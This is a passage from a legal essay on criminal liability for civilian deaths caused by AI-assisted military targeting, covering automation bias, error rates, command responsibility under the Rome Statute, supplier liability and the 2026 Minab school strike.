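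The dispute over the appeal also shows how missing data can mislead. Twelve military experts argued that only 4 per cent of the shells had missed military targets, and that this was no evidence of an intent to hit civilians. But Sense Centar reported that the trial judges had established the exact point of impact for only some of the shells that fell on Knin. A 4 per cent miss rate among those shells would not establish the same rate among all the shells fired.

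With AI-supported targeting, the main question is how the building came to be on the list, rather than where the bomb fell. In the invented strike, the bomb hit the building that the commander chose, so there was no aiming error of the kind that arises with artillery. The system's misidentification rate takes the place of the 200-metre margin. A prosecutor who argues that no honest officer could have trusted the score needs test results for similar buildings and imagery of similar age, as does a defence expert who argues that an honest officer could have. Using an average from another region would repeat the trial court's mistake of applying one margin to four towns. An error rate based only on strikes that somebody later checked would have the same weakness as the experts' 4 per cent.

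### The older evidence, and what AI does to it

Corn argues that civilian deaths justify suspicion and often a charge, but can seldom prove guilt alone. He thinks judges should consider the deaths together with what the commander knew about the enemy, the precautions she took, her conduct in other attacks, her response to violations by subordinates, and any motive, such as clearing an area of its inhabitants. Most of that information comes from a few familiar kinds of evidence, and AI affects each of them differently.

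| Evidence | What it can help to prove | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | What the commander wanted attacked, and within what limits | Adds: somebody also chooses the minimum score and the types of target, and those settings work much like orders |
| Messages | Doubts, warnings and motives | Removes some: staff may discuss a target less when software passes the file along. Adds any questions they type into the system |
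| Target file | The reasons for the attack and the doubts about it | Replaces: a score and selected data may take the place of a colleague's written reasoning |
| Casualty estimate | The civilian harm that the commander expected | Replaces: a calculated figure may take the place of a staff officer's estimate, without proving that anyone weighed it |
| Strike video | What the people watching could have seen | Adds: the software's labels may explain what a viewer thought she saw |
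| Testimony | What people noticed, said and believed | Removes the analyst who would have identified the target. Adds engineers who know the system but not the attack |

The change to the target file may matter most. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, lists what a decision-maker should learn from intelligence, including what the target provides to the enemy, how the analyst identified it, how the attack would affect civilians, and how certain the analyst is and why. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, also wants decision-makers to ask about other explanations for the same data. If an analyst had written "probably a workshop, because trucks come at night, though bakeries also get deliveries then", a commander who read it would have known that the building might be a bakery. From a score of 87 alone, she would learn only that there was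 some doubt.

A good file can therefore help a prosecutor more than a poor one. It can also help an honest commander, because it gives her something to follow up. Voss quotes the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, under which those who plan an attack must call for additional information in cases of doubt, even if the doubt is slight. A blurry picture might lead to a request for intercepted radar signals from the same place. Such a request is evidence of good faith, which is how Corn regards precautions generally. The absence of a request is harder to interpret, because the commander may have had no doubt, no time, or no interest in the answer.

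AI also weakens one of Corn's other categories. Corn reasons that a commander who means to harm civilians will rarely do so only once, so similar incidents suggest that the harm was no accident. This inference works because independent innocent mistakes rarely look alike, but software can repeat the same mistake many times. If it mistakes flour deliveries for rocket parts, several commanders could each bomb a bakery without meaning to harm civilians. The pattern is then evidence of a fault in the software. Once somebody learns of the pattern, further incidents are evidence against whoever carried on.

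### "The system told me"

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The system's operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) asks whether the operators would have been criminally responsible if the aircraft had been civilian.

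Their defence would be a mistake of fact, which excludes responsibility under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if it negates the mental element of the crime. Coco notes that lawyers sometimes call this a "failure-of-proof" defence, because if someone honestly mistook a civilian aircraft for a missile, the prosecutor has failed to prove that they knew it was civilian. The accused therefore does not have to prove that she trusted the machine, because the prosecutor has to exclude the reasonable possibility that she did.

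The mistake must also concern something that matters to the crime. An operator who attacks one civilian, believing the machine selected another, still intends to attack a civilian.

At the ICC, the belief must be honest but need not be reasonable. Coco accepts that even a very unreasonable belief defeats intent and knowledge, though judges may take its unreasonableness as a sign that the accused did not really hold it. The stricter test in the Galić judgment was whether a reasonable person could have believed that the target was a combatant.

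Coco distinguishes automation bias from complacency, a related kind of overtrust in which a person assumes that the machine is working properly and monitors it less carefully. For an investigator, the two differ in what evidence the person saw. The prosecutor can prove that the commander saw the contrary evidence if she watched the video, saw the washing and still believed the score, but not if she never opened the video. In the first case, the dispute is about what she concluded from that evidence.

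In Coco's analysis, both kinds of overtrust will usually defeat an ICC charge of attacking civilians, because the operator is not aware that the people are civilians. They may also defeat a charge based on recklessness if the operator was not aware of the risk of error. Under a negligence standard, however, the overtrust may itself be the failure to take reasonable care. Coco writes mainly about autonomous weapons under human supervision, but in one of the two scenarios an operator must authorise each attack, which is close to decision support. The analysis assumes that the operator trusted the machine, but at a trial that would be the fact in dispute.

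One way to test whether a commander really trusted the system is to check whether she also accepted its answers when they were inconvenient. Suppose that over three months it classified 200 buildings as military and 40 as civilian, and she accepted all 240 answers. That looks like real trust, however unwise. If she approved strikes on all 200 but also attacked 35 of the 40 classified as civilian, she was not relying on its judgement. She could have had an innocent reason, such as a known fault that made the software misclassify bunkers as houses, but she would need to have had that reason at the time.

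Trust in the AI is not honest if the person is wilfully blind. Coco cites the legal scholar Sarah Finnin's definition of wilful blindness, which requires that the accused realised there was a high probability that the circumstance existed, and purposely did not obtain final confirmation, in order to be able to deny knowledge. A score of 87 does not meet the first condition, because a 13 per cent risk of error is not a high probability. A tired analyst who skips the video to save time does not do so in order to deny knowledge. An officer meets all the conditions if she hears from the drone crew that the building is "almost certainly a bakery" and tells them to leave the video out of the file so that nobody can say she saw it.

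It is uncertain whether that would be enough at the ICC. Coco reports that Tim McFarland, who writes on autonomous weapons and the law, has proposed reading the Statute's definition of knowledge to include wilful blindness. Coco found no ICC case that had adopted this reading by 2023, and adds that a court which accepted it might still find that the officer had not intended civilians to be the object of the attack. That objection seems weak in the bakery case. The officer chose this building and had been told almost outright what it was. If the law treats her as knowing that it was civilian, she can hardly claim that she meant to attack something else.

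### Experiments on trust in machines

A defence lawyer who argues that the commander honestly deferred to the software can call psychologists as witnesses. The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gives such testimony less support than one might expect. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

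In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9 per cent. The cadets, who were about a third as numerous, did so 20 times. At the civilians' rate, they would have done so nearly 50 times. Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the source. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference to them.

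Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the result, but concede that they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were simply better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In addition, a classroom exercise for bonus points is very different from working in a targeting cell during a war.

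The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An investigator should therefore find out what the analyst had to do to reject a target. If approval took one click and rejection required a written explanation, the defence has a better argument that the analyst accepted the AI's suggestion without much thought.

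Experts appear less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four without it had all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and evidence of the bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. Several of the other studies had relied on paid online participants, who had little reason to be careful.

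Older research explains why the bias is so hard to remove. Coco cites experiments from the 1990s in which people aided by a machine did better than unaided people when the machine worked, and worse when it made an error. Pilots trusted automated warnings of engine fires too much even after the researchers told them the system could fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A system's good record therefore helps the defence, because it makes trust more reasonable and makes an operator more likely to miss a rare mistake.

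These percentages show that honest overtrust is common enough to be a reasonable possibility, so a prosecutor can't dismiss the defence as an invention. But no court could convict or acquit a particular analyst on them. To exclude honest overtrust, the prosecutor needs evidence about the particular analyst and file.

### Right nine times in ten

The thirty unread files with a score of 87 raised the problem of a commander who knows that some of her targets must be wrong, but not which ones. Suppose that nine out of ten buildings a system identifies as military really are military, and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance that the first *n* approved targets are all correct is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 52 per cent after seven approvals and passes 99 per cent after 44, when the expected number of wrong targets is 4.4. The risk for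 each building considered separately is still 10 per cent.

The 99 per cent figure assumes that the errors are independent. If every error comes from one outdated map that covers the whole town, the 44 targets might be all right or all wrong together. In that extreme case, the chance of at least one wrong target remains 10 per cent however many strikes the commander approves. She cannot be said to know the 99 per cent figure unless she also knows roughly how the system fails.

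If she does know it, a prosecutor might argue that she is virtually certain that continuing will kill civilians, which resembles the Rome Statute's test of awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The argument is strongest when applied to a standing order to strike everything the system flags, because the order and the 99 per cent figure then cover the same strikes. But the crime of attacking civilians requires her to know that a particular building is civilian, and, as with the thirty unread files, she does not.

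The argument would also apply to cautious commanders. Every commander in a long war knows that some targets will turn out to be wrong, even if careful human analysts chose them. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one mistake passes 99 per cent after 459 approvals. If that counted as knowledge about each attack, a cautious commander would become a war criminal by fighting for long enough. The first figure is therefore better treated as evidence that she was aware of a risk than as knowledge about any one attack. That awareness matters for a charge based on recklessness, where a court would have to ask whether taking a 10 per cent risk with each building was justified.

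A commander needs information about the particular building to get from the general risk to something closer to knowledge. Suppose damage assessments for the first 44 strikes identify four wrong targets, and all four came from the 11 files with imagery more than six months old. For the next file with old imagery, the commander should estimate the risk of a wrong target at about four in eleven, or 36 per cent. Suppose also that the file's video shows laundry on the roof, and that laundry is twelve times as common on homes as on military buildings. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 4 to 7 by twelve, giving 48 to 7, or a probability of about 87 per cent that the target is wrong.

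The figures are invented, but they show how two facts that an officer might easily have in front of her can raise a risk of one in ten to 87 per cent. A prosecutor would have to prove that she knew both facts and understood what they meant. Even then, a probability of 87 per cent is not certainty, though it would be high enough to satisfy the first condition of wilful blindness.

### The facts that strengthen an inference most

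**Known error rates** are mainly a starting point, because an investigator also has to establish which figure the person had heard. Imagine a town with 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are military workshops, and a system that classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 18 of the workshops and 98 of the other buildings, so only about 16 per cent of the buildings it flags are workshops. A salesman could still truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate. A commander who had heard only that figure might honestly believe that each target was very probably military, while an engineer who had seen the full results would know that most were not.

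**Review time** can help either side. If an analyst had a six-minute video open for twenty seconds, he did not watch all of it, which supports his claim that he did not know what it showed but may also suggest that he did not care. A short review can still be meaningful, as it was for the cadets who identified aircraft in seconds, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The time taken should therefore be judged against the time the particular file needed, and the same applies to the reported review times in Gaza. It also matters who set the pace, because an analyst with a quota of targets may have skipped the video to meet the quota rather than to avoid knowing what it showed.

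**Continued use after earlier errors** is stronger evidence, provided that the person knew of the errors and could have changed something. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges held that knowing of crimes and continuing to participate in the plan that produced them may support an inference of intent but does not compel it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since an honest mistaken strike is not a crime and using a targeting system is not a criminal plan. Still, a commander who learns that the software has marked three bakeries as workshops can no longer say it never occurred to her that a fourth target might be another bakery. What she did after learning of the errors may decide the case. Restricting the system to other kinds of target, or ordering a second check, suggests that she took the errors seriously. If she carried on as before and told her staff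 to stop sending damage reports, it is much harder to believe that the next wrongful strike was an honest mistake.

**Ignored warnings** about the particular target are usually the best evidence, because they can show that the commander knew of the risk to that building and not only of a general risk. A message saying "bakery, families upstairs", which she opened two minutes before she approved the strike, is stronger evidence for the prosecution than any error rate. The prosecutor still has to show that the message reached her and that she understood it. Anyone investigating the warnings before the Minab strike would have to show the same. If the system issued 200 alerts that day and 195 were false, she may have dismissed this one out of habit. If she answered "strike anyway", she will struggle to argue that she was relying on the score.

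## Looking beyond the operator: commanders, developers and suppliers

If the commander in the bakery strike made an honest mistake, she has committed no crime. But she did not choose the software, the score at which it opened a target file or the number of files her staff had to clear each day. Suppose a general two levels above her did. He had read a test report that found two in five buildings with scores between 80 and 90 were civilian. He set the minimum score at 80 anyway and kept the report to himself, so the commander did not know how unreliable the score of 87 was when she trusted it.

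The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* distinguishes two ways a superior can be criminally responsible. Superiors can be directly responsible for their own acts, such as giving an unlawful order, or they can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Lawyers call the second kind command responsibility.

### What Article 28 requires

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes committed by forces under their "effective command and control". The prosecutor must prove that the accused was a commander with that control, that the forces committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against it. The crime must also be "a result of" the failure to control the forces properly. Coco notes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in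 International Criminal Law* (2026) that it is disputed whether this requires proof of causation.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) sets out ten signs of it listed by the judges who tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They include the power to give orders and enforce them, discipline or remove members of the force, and send units into combat or withdraw them. The general plainly has this power over the commander, but the officer who bought the software and the engineer who wrote it do not.

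The knowledge requirement is much easier to meet than the one in Article 30. The ICC's pre-trial judges in the Bemba case read "should have known" as covering negligence. Vuletić, in *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons*, contrasts this with the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, where the test was whether the superior "had reason to know" and appeals judges warned against speaking of negligence at all. At the ICC, a general who never asked for damage reports could therefore be liable even if he had received no information pointing to a crime. Knowledge is harder to prove against civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to the text in *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, a page of CJAD, a University of Nottingham legal database.

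However, the commander must have known, or been at fault for not knowing, that the forces were committing or about to commit *crimes*. The general learned from the test report that the software often mistakes civilian buildings for military ones, but not that anyone was deliberately attacking civilians.

AI may help prosecutors prove that a commander failed to act. Bemba was serving an 18-year sentence for murder, rape and pillage by his troops when the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018, by three votes to two. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*, the majority held that he had faced limits in investigating crimes as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that this placed the bar for commanders "quite low". The ICC judges also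 tied the extent of the duty to what the commander was materially able to do. From headquarters, a general with an AI targeting system can raise the minimum score, exclude files with old imagery or switch the system off. If he did none of this after learning of the errors, he would find it hard to argue that he was too far away to act.

### When no subordinate committed a crime

The remaining element, a crime committed by a subordinate, is the one most likely to defeat the case. Command responsibility is derivative, so superiors answer for other people's crimes. A court can convict a superior who was only negligent, but Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed the crime in full, including its mental element, which requires more than negligence. If an operator's reliance on a machine kept her from forming the necessary intent, she committed no crime for which her superior could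 be held responsible.

| What people below the general knew | Crime by a subordinate, at the ICC | The general's liability under Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The commander knew it was a bakery with families above | Yes | Liable if he knew or should have known, and did not act |
| The commander suspected it and went ahead | Probably not | Probably none |
| The commander never checked, or checked and was still wrong | No | None |
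| An analyst knew and hid it from the commander | Yes, by the analyst | Liable if he knew or should have known what the analyst was doing, and did not act |

The analyst in the last row knew the building was a bakery and used an honest commander to bomb it. He could be guilty because Article 25 covers people who commit a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". An investigator who finds that the person who approved a strike was honest should therefore still ask what everyone else who handled the file knew.

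The second row shows how a legal gap at one level protects people at the levels above. A court that accepts recklessness as enough, as the Galić judges did, could convict the commander who suspected. A general who should have known what the commander was doing could then be liable too.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a superior can be liable when an autonomous weapon performs the outward act of a crime, such as hitting civilians, without any guilty mind. They rely on the law of excuses, under which a soldier with a serious mental disorder may escape punishment even though his commander had a duty to stop him. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, while no machine can ever form the mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument is weaker still for decision support, because the software only flagged the bakery, and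 the human who attacked it was honestly mistaken.

In Spadaro's analysis, nobody may be criminally responsible for the first wrongful attack with a faulty autonomous weapon, but that attack puts both the operator and her superior on notice. If the operator carries on with the required state of mind, she commits a crime, and a superior who lets her do so is liable. To avoid liability, the superior may have to order the weapon out of use until engineers have fixed it. With decision-support software, this reasoning works better where recklessness is enough for liability, because a commander who knows about the software's last error still may not know that the next building is civilian.

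### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy would solve the problem by treating the AI system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to train it by testing it and correcting its errors, monitor it, and intervene when it went wrong. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the system. Developers, procurement officers and operators could count as de facto commanders because they shape what the system recommends. Because Article 28 extends to negligence, they could be convicted if they should have known that unlawful attacks would follow.

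Scharf and Bazzy believe that courts could do this without a new treaty, but the text of the Statute makes that doubtful. Article 28 applies only when forces commit crimes, the ICC can try only natural persons, and even Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no capacity for intent. Under Article 22, judges must also interpret the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Vuletić sees the ban on analogy as an obstacle to applying command responsibility to machines.

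The proposal would conflict with Article 22 even if that article protects only the definitions of crimes, and not the rules on command responsibility, which is a way of being responsible for a crime. To find that the software had committed the crime of attacking civilians, a court would have to remove intent and knowledge from the definition of that crime.

Spadaro also objects that nobody can discipline a weapon or hand it over to a prosecutor. Effective control includes the ability to do these things, so a commander who can never do them lacks the control that Article 28 requires. Scharf and Bazzy concede much of this point when they move the duty to discipline onto humans. The relevant relationship is then the ordinary one between a commander and other people.

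Their list of duties is still sensible, and it does not depend on the fiction. Spadaro derives similar duties from a commander's supervision of human subordinates. These include training operators to understand how a system fails, requiring reports on its attacks, and limiting where and when people may use it. Vuletić adds that a commander breaches a duty of care by using an untested system or giving it to untrained staff. But the law lacks an international crime of neglecting these duties when no subordinate has committed a crime. Vuletić proposes such a crime for commanders who choose to deploy autonomous weapons near civilians. It would require that the commander was aware of the danger or culpably failed to recognise it, and it would carry a lighter sentence than a war crime.

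The other half of Scharf and Bazzy's proposal treats AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", with humans as their accessories. It relies on the Katanga judgment. The ICC first charged Germain Katanga as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly helped the attackers, including by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy conclude that a person who knowingly contributes to a risky AI system could likewise be an accessory to the unlawful attacks that result.

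But the people Katanga helped were fighters who meant to attack civilians. The court convicted him under Article 25(3)(d), which requires a group of persons acting with a common purpose. The accessory must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. A developer who foresees that software will make mistakes does not know of any such intention. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest that accessory liability could cover people who "should have known" what they were enabling, but that phrase comes from Article 28, not the Statute's rules on accessories. *Katanga* would help a prosecutor if a human group planned to attack civilians and somebody knowingly gave it the software to do so.

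Some writers would instead revive joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In its extended form, people who share a criminal plan are also liable for foreseeable crimes outside that plan. Scharf and Bazzy reject this, partly because the Rome Statute does not include it, and Coco adds that somebody must still have committed the further crime. The doctrine also would not apply to an air force that wages a lawful campaign with bad software, because there is no criminal plan.

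### The people who set the score and the pace

A prosecutor can also charge the general for his own decisions. The evidence is likely to be better than it is for the commander, who had a few minutes to decide and left an approval at 14:06. The general had weeks, and his decisions went through meetings, test reports and signed orders. A single change to the minimum score may also explain hundreds of strikes.

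Suppose the test report covered 100 buildings. Forty scored above 90, and two of those were civilian. The other 60 scored between 80 and 90, and 24 of those were civilian. By lowering the minimum score from 90 to 80, the general raised the number of targets from 40 to 100 and the number of wrong ones from two to 26. The risk he accepted was the 40 per cent error rate among the 60 buildings he added, even though he could truthfully say that the system was still right 74 per cent of the time overall.

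Press investigations cited by Scharf and Bazzy describe real decisions of this kind. According to these reports, Israel's Lavender system rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for their similarity to known militants, and the army treated those above a changing threshold as targets. A source told reporters that the numbers "changed all the time", depending on the threshold. An investigator would want to know who changed it and which test results that person had seen.

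An order that sets the pace of work can be just as revealing. Two analysts who each work eight hours have 960 minutes between them. If the general orders them to clear 240 files a day, they have four minutes for each, which is too short to watch a six-minute video. Anyone who has the order and the duty roster can do this calculation. If a staff officer showed it to the general and he confirmed the order, there is written proof that he knew his analysts could not check the targets properly. A vague demand for more targets, like the one an Israeli intelligence officer described to reporters, proves less, because a superior could have meant that the unit should add staff.

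It is harder to say what crime these documents prove. In one of Coco's scenarios, a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator where recklessness is enough, as it was in the Galić case. The general in the bakery example is one step further from the attack, because a commander reviewed the file and approved the strike. If he ordered her to strike everything that scored above 80, her approval was a formality and the attack was in substance his. If she was free to refuse, his lawyer will argue that he merely gave her a poor source of information. The prosecutor's best reply is that he withheld the report that would have given her a reason to refuse.

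At the ICC, the charge would probably fail on either version, because awareness of a 40 per cent risk is not knowledge. A charge of ordering a crime is also weak because the crime must occur or be attempted, and an honest commander has not committed one. Coco notes that the legal scholar Kai Ambos would classify ordering as a form of perpetration through another person. On that view, the commander's innocence would not matter, but the general's own lack of knowledge still would.

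Senior officers therefore leave better records than operators do, but those records tend to fall further short of what the law requires. They usually show that an officer knew about rates and risks, not who was in a particular building. The exception is a senior officer who chose or discussed a specific target. National law can be more useful. Under US military law, a general who suppressed a test report could be charged with dereliction of duty, which does not require a crime by anyone below him.

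In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a presumption that would make it easier to convict such a general. Courts would presume recklessness when a commander authorises a high-risk decision-support system, or fails to prevent its use, unless the commander can show due diligence. This makes practical sense because the commander's side holds the test reports. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused against any reversal of the burden of proof, and recklessness would not be enough for the ICC's crime of attacking civilians. The proposal has better prospects in a country whose law punishes reckless attacks, if its constitution allows the presumption.

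### Developers and suppliers

A developer who wants civilians to die is legally the easy case. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and shelters. If corrupting the data counts as an attack, the specialist is a perpetrator who used the enemy's weapon as a tool. Engineers who only want to sell a product are more likely to face a charge of aiding and abetting.

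Under the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal and similar courts, an aider must have contributed substantially to the crime but need not have agreed anything with the person who committed it. The mental element is disputed. Customary law requires only that aiders know they are assisting a crime. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied that test in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president who helped rebels in Sierra Leone. The Rome Statute instead requires that the aider act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

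An engineer might read in a customer's support messages that its officers are knowingly bombing homes, and keep improving the software they use. She could be guilty under the knowledge test, but under the purpose test she can answer that she wanted to keep the contract. A prosecutor could ask the judges to infer a criminal purpose from each further update, although the wish to make money is another reasonable explanation.

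Prosecutors at the ICC can avoid the purpose test when the customer is a group with a criminal purpose. Under Article 25(3)(d), they need only prove that a person intentionally contributed to the group's crime and knew that the group intended to commit it. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client will use it for crimes. The provision would cover the engineer if the officers were acting together, but not a supplier to an army that makes honest mistakes.

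All of these accessory charges require that someone else committed a crime. If the commander honestly believed the score of 87, there was no war crime for the supplier to assist, even if its engineers hid the system's trouble with bakeries to win the contract. National prosecutors might charge the engineers with fraud or negligent homicide, depending on the country.

Finding the right person to prosecute at a supplier is also difficult. Coco describes this as the "problem of many hands", in which programmers, companies, soldiers and politicians each shape part of what a system does. The ICC cannot try the company itself. Federal courts in the United States can convict corporations for crimes that their agents commit on the job, but Spadaro notes that German criminal law does not hold legal entities responsible. A manager who approved the test results is probably a better suspect than a programmer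 who wrote one component, because the manager is more likely to have seen how the whole system performed.

A developer may have finished the design years before the strike, and perhaps before the war. This gap does not in itself rule out liability for aiding and abetting, because courts have accepted help that was remote from the crime in time and place. It is a bigger obstacle if the prosecutor charges the developer as a perpetrator. Spadaro points out that the court would then have to ask whether IHL applied when the developer did the work, whether the work was connected to the armed conflict, and whether it caused the crime. In either case, the prosecutor has to prove what the developer knew at the time of the contribution, and someone who wrote an image classifier in peacetime could hardly have known about a particular unit's crimes in a later war.

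Suppliers of targeting software often keep working on it after delivery. They may correct errors, retrain models and answer users' questions during the war, and each of these acts is a new contribution, made with what the supplier knows by then. An investigator should therefore date each act separately and compare it with the dates on which reports of wrongful strikes reached the company. Release notes and support messages are better evidence of this timing than a company's public comments after a strike, such as those made after Minab by Palantir, the main contractor for Maven.

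## The Minab school strike of 2026 as a test case

Palantir's comments concerned the closest real counterpart to the invented bakery strike. On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in Iran's southern Hormozgan province. As in the bakery case, the missiles appear to have hit the intended building, and the mistake was in the target records. But the American planners had more time than the analyst in the invented case, who had only four minutes to look at a file. The school had stood in the same place for years, and the planners could have examined it at any time during the weeks of military build-up before the war.

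### The school, the base and the missiles

The school was next to a base of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show both inside one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A football pitch is visible from 2017, and by 2018 the school's walls were pink and blue. The school had its own website. The entry in the American target database was well over ten years old, so it predated all these changes.

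The fullest public account of the strike comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September 2026. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the report at length. The mission's staff interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, and studied satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. They placed the strike between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during the school week, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit children who had moved upstairs.

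The interval between the two hits matters for proving intent. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), which counts three missiles, asks whether American forces released the later ones without reassessing what the first had done. If planners scheduled all the missiles together, there was one decision to investigate. But anyone who ordered another missile after seeing the first explosion may have known something the planners did not. One reconstruction puts the first nine impacts in the area within about a minute and a half, which suggests a single plan. However, medics and a parent described a pause long enough for the principal to move pupils into a prayer room and telephone their families. Launch records would settle whether the missiles were scheduled together or ordered separately.

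The death toll also varies between sources. The mission counts at least 156 dead. A detailed list with the same total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 teachers, while Iran's Foreign Ministry reported more than 170 pupils killed. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a figure of 178, which includes 22 people killed the same day in a separate attack on a sports centre and nearby homes in Lamerd. The exact number would not affect a charge of attacking civilians, but a prosecutor charging manslaughter would have to prove who died.

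### What is known of the Pentagon's inquiry

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike without giving evidence, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. American military investigators then reached the preliminary view that US forces were probably responsible. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began that month and included interviews with service members involved in the strike.

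Officials later admitted a little more. Lotz (2026), in Axios' *UN report*, notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the school attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June, Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". He was denying that anyone intended to hit a school, but his remark is consistent with recklessness. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the results in July. The Pentagon raised the inquiry to a higher level but had still published nothing when the UN mission reported.

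Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed sources. Three told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", which the sources said contributed directly to the strike. One source said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because it was "obviously old info". Another said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the target database. The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

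Bloomberg and the Associated Press have reported further details of the inquiry. An analyst's note was in a system not connected to the targeting software. Staff had expected the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software at the centre of Maven, to flag stale data. Palantir replied it was not responsible for the underlying data.

These accounts are useful leads, but a court could not convict anyone on them. In CNN's account, people went ahead despite software warnings, while in the other, they waited for a warning that did not come. Both can be true if they concern different programs or different people. The difference is crucial for a prosecutor because an official who dismissed a warning knew of a risk, while a planner who took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were current may have made an honest mistake.

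### What Maven did in the war, and what is disputed about Minab

The US military used Maven to combine surveillance data and prepare targets for the campaign. Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude alongside Palantir's software, and can reportedly produce 1,000 target packages in an hour. The military said it struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, an average of almost 430 a day.

That pace makes it plausible that staff relied heavily on software during the war. It is much weaker evidence of how planners chose the school. The missiles hit it within about two hours of the first strikes, so planners had almost certainly selected the site before the war began. The prosecutor therefore needs to know how they prepared the first day's list, because the average workload over the next two weeks does not show how long anyone had to check the school's entry.

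People may have put the site in the database years earlier and Maven may have merely displayed it, so Maven's presence in the campaign does not prove that AI caused the mistake. The case would then resemble older failures that involved no AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials mislocated the intended target and failed to catch the error in outdated databases. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but nobody faced criminal charges.

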